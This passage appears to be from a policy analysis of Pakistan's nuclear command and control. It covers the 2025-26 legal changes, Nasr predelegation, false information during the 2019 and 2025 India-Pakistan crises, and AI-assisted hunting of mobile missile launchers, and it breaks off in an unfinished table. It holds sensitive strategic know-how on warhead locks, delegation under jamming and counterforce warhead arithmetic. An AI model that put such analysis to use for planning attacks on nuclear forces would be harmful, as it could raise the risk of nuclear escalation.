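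Both houses of parliament passed an amendment to Pakistan's nuclear law, the NCA Act of 2010, on 20 August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the abolished chairman with the army chief throughout the old Act and gives the new commander a seat. Another law of the same day, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), gives the army chief operational command of all the armed forces and oversight of matters with strategic implications.

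| | Until 27 November 2025 | After the changes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the NCA | Prime minister | Prime minister |
| Secretariat | SPD | SPD |
| Joint military post named in the NCA Act | Chairman, Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee | Army chief, as Chief of the Defence Forces |
| Operational control of nuclear forces | The same chairman | Army chief commands all armed forces; the new commander's share is unpublished |
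| Separate nuclear commander | None | Four-star army general, chosen on the army chief's recommendation |

Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says that Field Marshal Asim Munir, the army chief, will exercise full command over SPD. An Asia Times article replies that the prime minister still chairs the NCA and that the amendment does not transfer authority over nuclear use to an officer. The Asia Times article is right about the text of the amendment, but it predates the laws of August 2026. Khan writes that the 2010 Act lets the prime minister delegate his powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or to the head of SPD. If he is right, replacing the chairman's title throughout the Act lets a prime minister delegate those powers to Munir.

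The changeover also left the chain of command unclear for almost nine months, because the NCA Act still assigned functions to an office that no longer existed. Parliament backdated its correction to 27 November 2025. That may settle the legal position, but it would not have helped an officer who had to decide whose order was valid in a crisis before the correction.

The army's control of the new post could also cause trouble with the air force and navy, which have their own nuclear forces. Dr Mazari, a critic quoted by Dawn, warns that an army officer's power over their promotions could create lasting resentment.

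### Is the Army Rocket Force conventional only?

According to Small Wars Journal's *Pakistan's Army Rocket Force* (2025), Pakistan's prime minister announced the Army Rocket Force Command on 13 August 2025, and the official statement described it as a conventional missile force, with nuclear delivery remaining under SPD. Its size and structure are secret. The Diplomat (2025) reported that it would answer to army headquarters, not to the NCA or a strike corps (one of the army's main attacking formations), and would have its headquarters away from the nuclear command centres. Banerji, however, cites earlier media reports that it worked under I Corps, a strike corps, and suggests that this may change now that Raza is in place.

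South Asian Voices describes the Rocket Force as exclusively conventional but calls the evidence that it is separate from the nuclear forces inconclusive. No public evidence contradicts the official claim, and Pakistan has a good reason to keep the two apart because it wants to fire conventional missiles without India mistaking them for nuclear ones. However, Indian radar still cannot show what a missile carries. Munir also already commands both the Rocket Force and the nuclear forces, and the separation would be less convincing if Raza took charge of the Rocket Force.

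### Cold Start, Nasr and full spectrum deterrence

India spent ten months mobilised against Pakistan in 2001–2002 without attacking. Moving its army to the border had taken so long that Pakistan could move its own and foreign governments could step in. Indian planners responded with Cold Start, in which battle groups kept near the border would attack with little or no notice, probably after a terrorist attack. They would take limited ground and stop before Pakistan had reason to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan has planned for Cold Start, whether or not it exists as a doctrine. A Stimson Center article calls it "non-existent", while Khan says that India refined it under the name "proactive operations".

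Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai set up Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division (SPD) and ran it for 15 years, according to the introduction to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Conversation with Gen. Khalid Kidwai* (2015). In early 2002 he named four conditions for nuclear use: the loss of much territory, the destruction of much of the armed forces, economic strangulation and severe internal instability. A shallow Indian attack might meet none of them, and a threat to destroy Indian cities over the loss of 20 km of desert is not very believable.

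Pakistan unveiled the Nasr in 2011 to close this gap. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that its range is too short to hit strategic targets in India, so the obvious targets are Indian troops. Kidwai later described the change as a move from "minimum credible deterrence" to "full spectrum deterrence", which adds battlefield weapons to those for striking cities and bases. According to a columnist in The Friday Times (2023), SPD officers privately insist that the Nasr is not an offensive option.

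The Nasr did not stop India's attacks of May 2025, which came from the air. CLAWS's *Pakistan Army Rocket Force Command Signals A Doctrinal Shift in Pakistan's Deterrence* (2026), from the Indian army's think tank, quotes an SPD official saying that deterrence "by definition has failed" once an enemy uses force. CLAWS takes this as an admission that deterrence failed, though the official may only have been defining the term. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) argues that conventional forces, including the Rocket Force, have since displaced nuclear weapons from the centre of Pakistani strategy. If so, Pakistan has less need to send the Nasr forward early, because it could first use conventional rockets against an Indian column.

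### The argument for predelegation

The case that Pakistan must let local commanders fire the Nasr runs as follows:

1. The missile has a short range, so its launchers must be near the front.
2. Indian forces may overrun or destroy them there.
3. Bombing, jamming or cyberattack may cut the launchers off from the NCA.
4. A cut-off commander without authority to fire would lose the weapons without using them.
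5. Pakistan built the weapons for exactly this battle, so it must give him that authority beforehand.

Pakistan's official reply is that the NCA will keep central control of every weapon, including battlefield ones, in all conditions of war. But according to Khan's summary of officials' assurances, the NCA will also have plans for "organized pre-delegation". This could mean a list of people who would take over the NCA's powers if its members died, which is compatible with central control. It could also mean giving commanders in the field conditional authority to launch, which would contradict the official reply. Khan doesn't say which he means, so his summary leaves open whether a field commander could ever launch without an order from the NCA.

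### How near, and how early?

Pakistan can fire the Nasr from well behind the front line. If the target is a column of Indian tanks already inside Pakistan, the launcher can be 60 km from the leading tank, deeper in Pakistani territory. An Indian force advancing 30 km a day would need two days to reach it, and the launcher is a truck that can drive away. Pakistan would have to put launchers much closer to the border only if it wanted to hit Indian forces still assembling in India.

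Pakistan could also send the warheads forward late. If fitting a warhead takes six hours and the drive from storage is 100 km at 40 km an hour, the Indian force would gain about 11 km in that time. That is a small loss of ground in return for keeping the warheads locked up until the leaders are sure they face an invasion. But India's air force might bomb the roads and the storage sites. Khan expects that short-range weapons will probably leave their garrisons during a crisis, because survival will matter more than safety once war looks likely. I don't think either choice is obviously right for Pakistan, and its leaders may not know which is better until they see how the air war is going.

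### "Use it or lose it"

The slogan's assumption that losing the weapons would be worse than firing them is doubtful for Pakistan as a whole. If a battery were lost with four warheads, Pakistan would lose a little over 2 per cent of its arsenal of about 170. It has few to spare, because that estimate has not changed since 2023, when *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and Johns, 2023) projected that the arsenal could reach 200 by 2025. But firing the four could bring Indian nuclear retaliation against the whole country. A government that still had its longer-range missiles would have good reason to accept the loss.

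The capture of a warhead is a more serious worry than its destruction. But a crew could prevent capture by retreating or disabling the warhead, and would not need authority to fire it in either case.

The slogan describes the pressure on leaders more convincingly than the pressure on crews. Jeffrey McCausland, whose essay the Stimson Center article discusses, warns that Pakistan's army would have to use the Nasr early in a battle, before Indian forces got deep into the country. The NCA would face that pressure even if it had perfect communications and had delegated no launch authority. In a war scenario that South Asian Voices published in 2017, an Indian corps threatens to cut Pakistan in two, Pakistan deploys its Nasr batteries, and nuclear war follows after SPD, not a local commander, authorises their use.

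### Cut links, codes and conditional orders

A launch order can be very short, which makes a battery harder to cut off completely. Suppose jamming is so heavy that a message has a 5 per cent chance of getting through in any given minute. If each minute is independent, which may not be true of real jamming, the chance that the message arrives within ten minutes is about 40 per cent, and within an hour it is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. A battery that can wait or retreat therefore has much less need of its own launch authority than one with tanks in sight. Khan says that Pakistan has several layers of backup communications, but the details are secret, so outsiders cannot check how reliable they would be.

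Even a commander with authority can't fire a locked weapon without the code. Khan thinks that Pakistani warheads "likely" have codes built in at assembly, and that SPD would release the matching codes only after the NCA had authorised use. If so, Pakistan could move a complete weapon to the front and keep it unusable until then. Khan, a retired officer, is well informed, but this is his judgement, and Pakistan does not publish the design of its locks.

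Press accounts have long reported that Pakistan has a two- or three-person rule, under which nobody can arm a weapon or authenticate an order alone. Such a rule protects well against one unstable or disloyal officer, but less well in a surrounded battery, where the two or three officers share the same fear, have heard the same rumours and have no working radio.

Many arrangements are possible between full central control and letting the battery decide for itself when to fire. The NCA could release codes to a commander well behind the front, who would be easier to reach and less likely to be overrun. It could also give a battery an order that expired after 12 hours and applied only if Indian armour had crossed a particular river. Such an order would be conditional predelegation, which fits both Khan's phrase and Arceneaux and Feaver's classification of Pakistan. Its weakness is that a battery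 that had lost contact would have to judge for itself, with poor information, whether the conditions were met.

The argument for predelegation shows that Pakistan would be under pressure to hand over codes early in a ground war, but not that it must do so. A plan for handing them over may well exist. There is no public evidence that Nasr crews hold standing authority to fire in peacetime, and they could not use such authority to launch a nuclear weapon while the warheads are in storage.

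### Could automation take the place of delegation?

In 2012 Pakistan's military announced that it had used a "fully automated" Strategic Command and Control Support System in a cruise missile test. It said the system gave decision makers a round-the-clock picture of the forces and tracked the missile live in flight. These are support tasks, and the military did not claim that the system released codes or chose when to fire.

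Remote unlocking would go further, because SPD would send a coded signal straight to the lock inside the warhead and nobody at the battery would ever hold the code. Pakistan could then send the Nasr forward early with much less fear of a rogue crew. But the warhead would need a receiver, which would give an attacker an electronic way in. A random forgery would have only about one chance in 18 billion billion of matching a 64-bit authentication code, but a spy who stole the key, or a flaw in the software, would be much more dangerous. An attacker might also be able to lock the weapons permanently.

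A battery that has lost contact cannot receive a remote unlocking signal, so a designer might be tempted to make the lock open automatically after several hours without contact. India could then unlock Pakistan's battlefield weapons by jamming their radios, perhaps without realizing it, and a broken aerial could have the same effect.

Better data links are a safer way to reduce the pressure to delegate launch authority. Software can switch a message between radio, cable and satellite faster than an operator can, and a receiver that does not transmit does not reveal its location. But a link that also reports the battery's position and condition has to transmit, and India could use those transmissions to find the launcher. If all the routes run on the same software, a single fault could disable them all.

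A lock could instead disable the warhead when someone moves it outside a set area, which would address the fear of capture. But the lock would depend on satellite navigation, so jamming or false signals could disable a weapon that was still inside that area. It would also extend Pakistan's reliance on China's BeiDou navigation system to the warhead itself.

A machine that fired the Nasr automatically when India crossed a threshold would need that threshold as a number, such as kilometres of territory lost or brigades destroyed. Kidwai kept his four conditions vague so that India could not plan an attack that stopped just short of them. Pakistan could program only rough versions of the territorial and military conditions, because a battery's sensors could not measure an economic blockade or internal unrest. If India learned the numbers, it would know how far it could go without triggering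 a launch.

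## False information and strikes near command sites in the crises of 2019 and 2025

A rule that ties a nuclear alert to battlefield events works only if the reports of those events are true. India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory in February 2019 and again in May 2025, and both times officials and news outlets got basic facts wrong while leaders were still deciding what to do next. If either country had relied on a machine to recognise a nuclear attack, the machine would probably have had to use similarly unreliable information.

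### February 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan, and on 26 February its aircraft bombed what it called the group's training camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan. Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs in Indian-administered Kashmir the next day. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot, whom it released on 1 March.

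India said the Balakot raid had killed a very large number of militants. Pakistan said the bombs had landed among trees, and commercial satellite pictures taken days later showed the main buildings still standing. Critics accused the Indian Air Force of exaggerating the damage, as Christopher Clary recalls in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). The two sides still disagree about the air battle. India says it shot down an American-made F-16, which Pakistan denies, and Pakistan says it shot down a second Indian jet, which India denies. Pakistan's military spokesman announced the capture of two pilots before correcting the number to one.

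During the battle an Indian air-defence crew misidentified an Indian Mi-17 helicopter and shot it down near Srinagar, killing the six men on board and a civilian on the ground. The air force chief later called this a big mistake. The helicopter was a slow aircraft over Indian territory, close to its own base, and should have been one of the easier aircraft to identify that day.

Accounts of the following night are much less certain. Reuters, citing unnamed officials, reported that India threatened to fire at least six conventional missiles at Pakistan, and that Pakistan promised to answer with more. India's high commissioner in Islamabad at the time later put the number of Indian missiles at nine. Modi said twelve in an election speech and attributed the figure to an American official. None of these accounts establishes that India had missiles ready to fire.

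The Indian navy added to the confusion on 17 March, when it announced that its deployment during the crisis had included "nuclear submarines". Some reports took this to mean that India had deployed the Arihant, its only ballistic-missile submarine at the time. But "nuclear" can refer to a submarine's propulsion as well as its weapons, and India was also leasing a nuclear-powered attack submarine from Russia.

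Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state during the 2019 crisis, wrote in his memoir that his Indian counterpart told him Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's army chief denied this and told Pompeo he believed India was preparing its own. No public evidence confirms either belief, and Pompeo had an interest in making his role sound important.

### May 2025

The fighting of 2025 was much heavier. The table mostly follows Clary's chronology, with all times in Pakistani time, half an hour behind India's.

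| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir; India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement |
| 7 May | India strikes nine sites that it links to militants; Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft |
| 7–9 May | Pakistan appears to send drones into India on two nights; India attacks Pakistani air-defence sites after each |
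| 9 May, 9:00 pm | Vice President JD Vance calls Modi to warn of escalation |
| 10 May, 1:45 am | Pakistan's military spokesman announces that Indian missiles have fallen on India |
| 2:30 am | India strikes Nur Khan air base, one of at least eleven sites it attacks that night |
| 7:30 am | Pakistan's military says the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| 8:45 am | Pakistan's head of military operations tries the hotline to his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
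| 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says no meeting is scheduled |
| 3:00 pm | The two officers agree on a ceasefire from 4:30 pm |

Pakistan's military publicly denied the drone attacks of the first two nights. India presented its strikes on Pakistani radars as a response to those attacks, but Pakistanis who believed the denial would have seen the strikes as unprovoked. Clary thinks that even Pakistanis who accepted India's version may have considered strikes on Karachi and Lahore disproportionate to drones over smaller Indian cities.

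In the 1:45 am announcement, the spokesman said India had fired six missiles, five of which landed on the Indian city of Amritsar and one on Adampur. Clary finds no evidence that this happened. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own missiles, or may have misread signs of the Indian attack that came 45 minutes later. The second possibility is worse for nuclear command, because Pakistan's leaders would have been acting on false information about where missiles were going.

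Researchers still disagree about who fired first that night. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a study for a British think tank, McClafferty (2026) writes that India began its missile strikes at 1:10 am. Clary, one of her two sources for this, quotes an Indian briefing that said Pakistani missiles began attacking Indian air bases at about the same minute. McClafferty also places the Nur Khan strike half an hour earlier than Clary does.

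### The strike on Nur Khan

Nur Khan is in Rawalpindi, next to the capital, and shares a large military compound with the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), the secretariat of Pakistan's nuclear command. Clary puts SPD's offices more than a kilometre from the base, while a news report carried by BusinessWorld puts them just over a mile (about 1.6 km) away. In the same report, an official who visited the base the day after the attack said it had destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling plane, which was in the air at the time. A senior Indian officer said the attack hit an operations command centre. In December 2025 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed damage and injuries at the base, according to The Hitavada's *Pak's Foreign Minister confirms India's strikes on Nur Khan Air Base* (2025).

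India certainly meant Pakistan's leaders to notice the strike on Nur Khan air base. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, paused at a briefing to point out that "Chaklala is Islamabad", referring to the compound that contains the base. The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025) reports that an American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command. Clary also cites an Indian media report that intercepted messages suggested Pakistan feared further attacks on its command systems. But he sees no evidence that India was aiming at SPD, and thinks India remained "several doors away" from the nuclear one.

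Kimball (2026) disagrees, writing in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked "nuclear weapons-related infrastructure" in 2025, but he doesn't name the target or give evidence. Nur Khan fits the description only if an air base near a nuclear headquarters counts as such infrastructure.

American alarm probably began before the strike on Nur Khan. Press accounts summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* say that top officials became particularly worried after the strike, but Vance had called Modi more than five hours before it. McClafferty relays a Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence had picked up signs of a BrahMos launch at Pakistan on 9 May, which raised fears of nuclear escalation. This can't be the whole explanation, since debris suggests that India had already fired BrahMos missiles on 7 May. Clary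 thinks the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons.

### Kirana Hills, a forged bulletin and a missing recording

A rumour also spread that India, which had attacked Sargodha air base, had hit an alleged nuclear storage site in the nearby Kirana Hills. Bharti denied it. According to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that, on the information available to it, no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked or released radiation. A missile could damage a tunnel entrance without releasing radiation, so the IAEA's statement is stronger evidence against a leak than against a strike. But the evidence for a strike is very poor. Clary traces the rumour to false posts about radiation and to unidentified video of an explosion in some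 hills, and the fact-checking site Factly dated one of the clips to 2015.

The most elaborate forgery was a supposed Pakistani government "Radiological Safety Bulletin" confirming a leak. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* traces its spread through verified accounts on X to an article on the Indian site OpIndia. The Pakistani site Soch Fact Check lists its errors, including a fictitious hospital, the phrase "shickling mechantem", and a radioactive source called "Indium 192", probably meant to be iridium-192, which industry uses to inspect welds. *'Confidential' Memo Does NOT Prove Radiation Leak In Northern Pakistan* (Malashenko, 2025) also concludes that the bulletin was probably forged. The errors do not show whether a person or an image generator made it. The post Malashenko examined is dated 13 May, three days after the ceasefire, so there is no sign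 that the bulletin affected any decision during the fighting.

The evidence that the most alarming fabrication existed is much weaker. According to Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread within hours of the Nur Khan strike, along with AI-made satellite images and videos of damaged airfields. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, repeat the claim about the recording and the images, but their links for it lead back to Modern Diplomacy. The recording may exist, but neither commentary names the commander, links to the recording or cites anyone who examined it.

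Repetition of this kind could badly mislead a program that counts reports. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent estimate that Pakistan has raised its nuclear alert, and treats each report as four times likelier if the alert is real than if it is not. One report raises the estimate to about 4 per cent. Five reports raise it to about 91 per cent if the program treats them as independent, but if four of them were copied from the first, the estimate should stay at about 4 per cent. Human analysts make this mistake too, though they can telephone the source to check.

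### The meeting that Pakistan announced and denied

Pakistan's clearest nuclear signal lasted about three hours. At 7:30 am on 10 May 2025, its military told Reuters that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. An analyst quoted in Nukta's *Pakistan summons top nuclear body amid escalation with India* called this a "soft nuclear signal". Defence Minister Khawaja Asif then said that no meeting had taken place or was scheduled, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Pakistan minister denies nuclear body meeting after offensive launched on India* (2025). In the same interview, which The Sun also reported, he described nuclear use as "a very distant possibility".

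Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders probably wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, before 8:00 am, and Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call. The announcement may therefore have been a message to Washington. Indian planners would have been wrong to treat it as proof that Pakistan was preparing to use nuclear weapons.

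The denial should not have reassured them either. If the United States did detect a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness on 8 or 9 May, as Clary speculates, the change came before anyone announced a meeting. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, argues in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that India and Pakistan often make nuclear threats through "rhetorical noise", without raising their alert levels. A computer that monitored official statements for signs of preparation would have trouble detecting unannounced changes in readiness and distinguishing such threats from real preparation.

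### What a missile's track cannot show

A radar measures a missile's position and speed, neither of which depends on whether the warhead is nuclear. While a ballistic missile coasts above the atmosphere, its weight has no effect on its path. Lower down, air slows the warhead at a rate of ρv²/2β, where ρ is the density of the air, v is the warhead's speed, and β is its mass divided by the product of its drag coefficient and cross-sectional area. A nuclear and a conventional warhead with the same weight and shape have the same β, so they slow down identically. A cruise missile's engine and autopilot can keep it at the same speed and height with either type of warhead.

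The track also provides little information about the exact target until very late. Suppose a radar at Nur Khan first detects a low-flying missile 48 km away, and the software can estimate its heading to within two degrees. At that distance the error is 1.7 km on either side, about as far as SPD's offices are from the base. If the two sites lie side by side across the missile's path, the software can't tell which one the missile is heading for until it is about 23 km away. At 950 metres a second that leaves 24 seconds, and the missile could still turn.

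Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan was nuclear, according to NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*. The figure is physically plausible, because a BrahMos covers 28 to 43 km in that time, slightly less than the range at which a ground radar can detect it. But Sanaullah is a politician who was describing the danger on television, and radars nearer the border might have given more warning. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* also treats the figure as unverified.

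*Crisis by Confusion*, from the Pakistani institute CISS, calls the BrahMos dual-capable (able to carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead). A Pakistani officer who shares that unconfirmed belief would have to rely on context outside the missile's track to judge which warhead it carried. India had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, had apparently fired the same missile with conventional warheads three days earlier, and was attacking several air bases at once, all of which pointed strongly to a conventional raid.

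India faced the same problem that night. Its air defences apparently intercepted a Pakistani missile near Sirsa, about 130 km from the border. Indian press accounts identified the missile as a conventional Fatah-II, but Pakistan's nuclear-capable Ghaznavi, which has a range of about 300 km, could also have reached the same place.

### Three moments as a machine would have received them

The table lists the information an automated assessment system might have received at three points in the two crises if it merged radar tracks, official statements and news reports. Neither country is known to use such a system for nuclear decisions.

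| Moment | Information available | Readings still open |
|---|---|---|
| Indian air defence near Srinagar, 27 February 2019 | Pakistani jets in the area; a slow, low aircraft near the air base | Indian helicopter; Pakistani drone |
| Pakistani command, about 2:30 am on 10 May 2025 | Missiles approaching Rawalpindi and other bases; decoy drones; two days of attacks on radars | Conventional raid; attack on SPD; opening of a wider attack on nuclear forces |
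| Indian command, 7:30 to 10:30 am the same day | Pakistani missile attacks overnight; the announced meeting; a hotline call; the denial | Preparation for nuclear use; signal to Washington; attempt to end the fighting |

Automation might well have helped in the first case. A computer can instantly compare a radar track with a list of friendly flights, provided that someone has entered the flight and the helicopter's identification equipment is working. If either condition had failed, the computer would have made the same error faster.

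The strike on Nur Khan is a harder test. If Pakistan had programmed a warning of "attack on nuclear command" for any missile predicted to land within 2 km of SPD, which sounds like a sensible rule, the warning would probably have gone off that night. The preceding attacks on air-defence radars would have strengthened the alarm, because a country might also destroy radars to begin an attack on its enemy's nuclear forces. Clary reads those attacks as limited replies that also happened to make later air raids easier. Without access to India's intentions, a system could not have determined which explanation was right before the missile landed.

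By the third moment, India had hours to work with. The hotline call at 8:45 am was good evidence that Pakistan wanted to talk, but a program that gave most weight to missile launches and nuclear announcements might have underrated it. A program could also record the announcement and the denial as conflicting facts, when political judgement was needed to see that together they might mean a government was looking for a way out of the crisis.

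### Why the fighting stopped

Pakistan did not have to act within 45 seconds, because it could wait for the explosions at Nur Khan, which soon showed that the warheads were conventional. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan reportedly keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, so it may have had no nuclear missile ready to fire. Dar said the strike left Pakistan "with no option but to retaliate", but Pakistan retaliated with conventional weapons.

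Both governments also limited what they attacked. There is no evidence that either sent piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and Clary judges that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability Under Pressure*, warns against mistaking the episode for a collapse of deterrence. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from the two countries. She concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate, and that both sides thought they could control it.

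The channels that ended the fighting were slow and old-fashioned. After the unanswered call at 8:45 am, Pakistan repeated its request through its mission in New Delhi at about 11:30. The heads of military operations spoke briefly at 12:45 pm and reached agreement at 3:00 pm, more than six hours after the first attempt. Rubio passed messages between the capitals in the meantime, though Clary compares the United States to an "imperfect telephone". India says its officer missed the first call because he was in meetings, but Clary thinks the government was probably deciding what he should say. The delay did no visible harm, and it may have given both governments time to decide they had done enough.

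Two crises that ended without disaster are a small sample, and both sides may have drawn the wrong lesson from them. India believes it showed that it can strike deep inside Pakistan without starting a nuclear war, while Pakistan believes its retaliation took away that option. One of McClafferty's interviewees called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, because it encourages both to take greater risks next time. Clary similarly told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended.

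## Using AI to find mobile missiles

An air base such as Nur Khan never moves, so an enemy can plan an attack on it years ahead. Pakistan and North Korea carry most of their nuclear missiles on trucks that also raise and fire them, called transporter-erector-launchers (TELs), and rely on an enemy not knowing where the trucks are. If computers could find TELs reliably, both countries would lose much of their protection against a disarming strike. No public evidence shows that India or South Korea can track an entire force of TELs.

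### From a tip-off to a target

Finding a mobile missile starts with a cue about where to look, because no satellite can take sharp pictures of a whole country at once. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain that a radar satellite can either scan a wide area at low resolution or hold its beam on one spot for a sharp image. The cue may be a spy's report, an empty garage at a missile base or a radio transmission, which a group of small satellites can locate by triangulation. Missile crews can avoid giving away their position by radio if they use land lines or very short bursts. They can also hide among decoy transmitters, for which generative AI could supply false traffic. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds of decoys for each real transmitter would be fairly cheap.

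A sensor then has to produce an image. Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they have for about 30 per cent of hours over land. They have far fewer usable hours if the attacker has to see every target at once. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American bomber and submarine bases, and found only 64 hours out of 8,760 when a satellite could have photographed all four. Radar works at night and through cloud. Aircraft and drones can carry radar much closer to the target, but they cannot fly over an enemy in peacetime, and air defences can shoot them down in a war.

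Machine learning helps most with the next step, searching the images. Suppose 20 launchers are on the road among 100,000 ordinary trucks, and a program finds 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher. It would flag 19 launchers and about 100 trucks, which a few analysts could check quickly instead of searching all the images themselves.

The program does much worse if the launcher looks like a lorry. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle outwardly identical to a common lorry, of which it had hundreds of thousands. The two would have looked the same in even the sharpest satellite picture. A country may also keep its best disguises for wartime, so the attacker has no pictures of them to train the program on. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that the attacker could learn to recognise them in the short run-up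 to a nuclear war.

After finding a launcher, the attacker has to follow it from one image to the next. One type of radar detects only moving vehicles, so it loses a launcher that parks. If a truck enters a tunnel and a similar one comes out an hour later, software can compare their size, speed and route to estimate the chance that they are the same vehicle. It can also learn which roads and hiding places a unit prefers. But the software can only estimate where the launcher is, and its estimates get worse if the crew varies its habits.

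Finally, somebody has to approve the attack and send the coordinates to a weapon, which takes time to arrive. Suppose it takes five minutes to send down an image, 20 for analysts to find the launcher, five to give the order and five for the missile to fly. The launcher would then have 35 minutes to drive away. Software that did the analysts' work in one minute would cut this to 16 minutes and shrink the area where the launcher could be by almost four-fifths. However, the software could find the launcher only if it appeared in an image.

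### How quickly a position goes out of date

A launcher that can drive in any direction at speed v will be somewhere within a circle of radius vt after a delay t. The circle's area is π(vt)², so doubling the delay quadruples it. If each warhead destroys launchers within a radius r, the attacker needs roughly (vt/r)² warheads to cover the circle. The table uses a speed of 40 km/h and an illustrative lethal radius of 3 km.

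| Time between the image and the explosion | Radius | Area | Warheads, by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 1.2 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 sq km | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 44 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 sq km | 711 |

These figures are slightly too low, because circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. Covering the whole five-minute area takes three warheads, although one covers about 80 per cent of it. Covering the 30-minute area takes more than 50.

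Few launchers are free to drive in any direction. On a single road, a launcher could be anywhere along a 40 km stretch after 30 minutes, and seven warheads would cover that stretch. Fetter and Sankaran give similar numbers for an attack with long-range missiles: between several and a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or drive off-road.

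India does not have enough warheads for this. It would need about 5,500 to use 44 warheads on each of Pakistan's roughly 126 land-based launchers, and it has about 190. Even one warhead per launcher would use up two-thirds of the arsenal. India could attack this way only if its information on the launchers' locations was at most a few minutes old, or if most of the launchers were still in their garrisons.

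### The chance of missing one

Suppose a country has 20 launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Even if the attacker destroys everything it finds, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives. To have an even chance of finding all 20, the attacker would need about a 96.6 per cent chance of finding each one.

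The calculation's reassuring result for the defender depends heavily on the assumption that each launcher is found or missed independently of the others. Suppose instead that the attacker's network finds every launcher nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, perhaps because of a storm or a jammer. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being found, but the chance that any survive is now only 10 per cent. In a less extreme case, the network finds each launcher with a probability of 99 per cent on four days in five and 54 per cent on the fifth. The average is still 90 per cent, and the chance that at least one launcher survives is about 35 per cent.

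Launchers in the same force share weaknesses. They may use the same radios, roads and kind of shelter, and one spy or stolen movement plan could expose them all. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that a force that depends on concealment can become completely vulnerable almost overnight, perhaps without its owner knowing. The attacker's software can also repeat the same error across launchers. If a new kind of netting hides one launcher from the program, it may hide all 20 in the force, and the attacker then faces the entire force instead of one or two survivors.

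### Can mobile missiles still hide?

Lieber and Press think better computers have weakened the two usual ways to protect nuclear weapons, hardening them and hiding them. They calculate that the best American submarine-launched missile had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a typical hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance in 2017. Their argument about hiding is harder to put into numbers because it depends on what the defender does. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Lieber and Press assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other sensors help fill the gaps.

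An unnamed applicant in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that a mobile missile launcher can evade tracking because it can drive 16 km in 24 minutes. Satellite orbits are predictable, so the crew can hide while a satellite is overhead and move only when none is. After three such moves, the launcher could be 48 km from where the attacker last saw it without the attacker knowing it had moved. But the crew would need a hiding place every 16 km or so, and would have to know about all the satellites and drones that might be watching. The applicant calls these findings tentative.

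In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated radar satellites hunting for mobile missile launchers and modelled attacks on a peer and a weaker adversary. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that the defender could disrupt it with cheap or already available countermeasures. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), he adds that other scholars assume the defender will operate its missiles badly. In his model, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep the missiles safe.

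| Study | Sensors | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|
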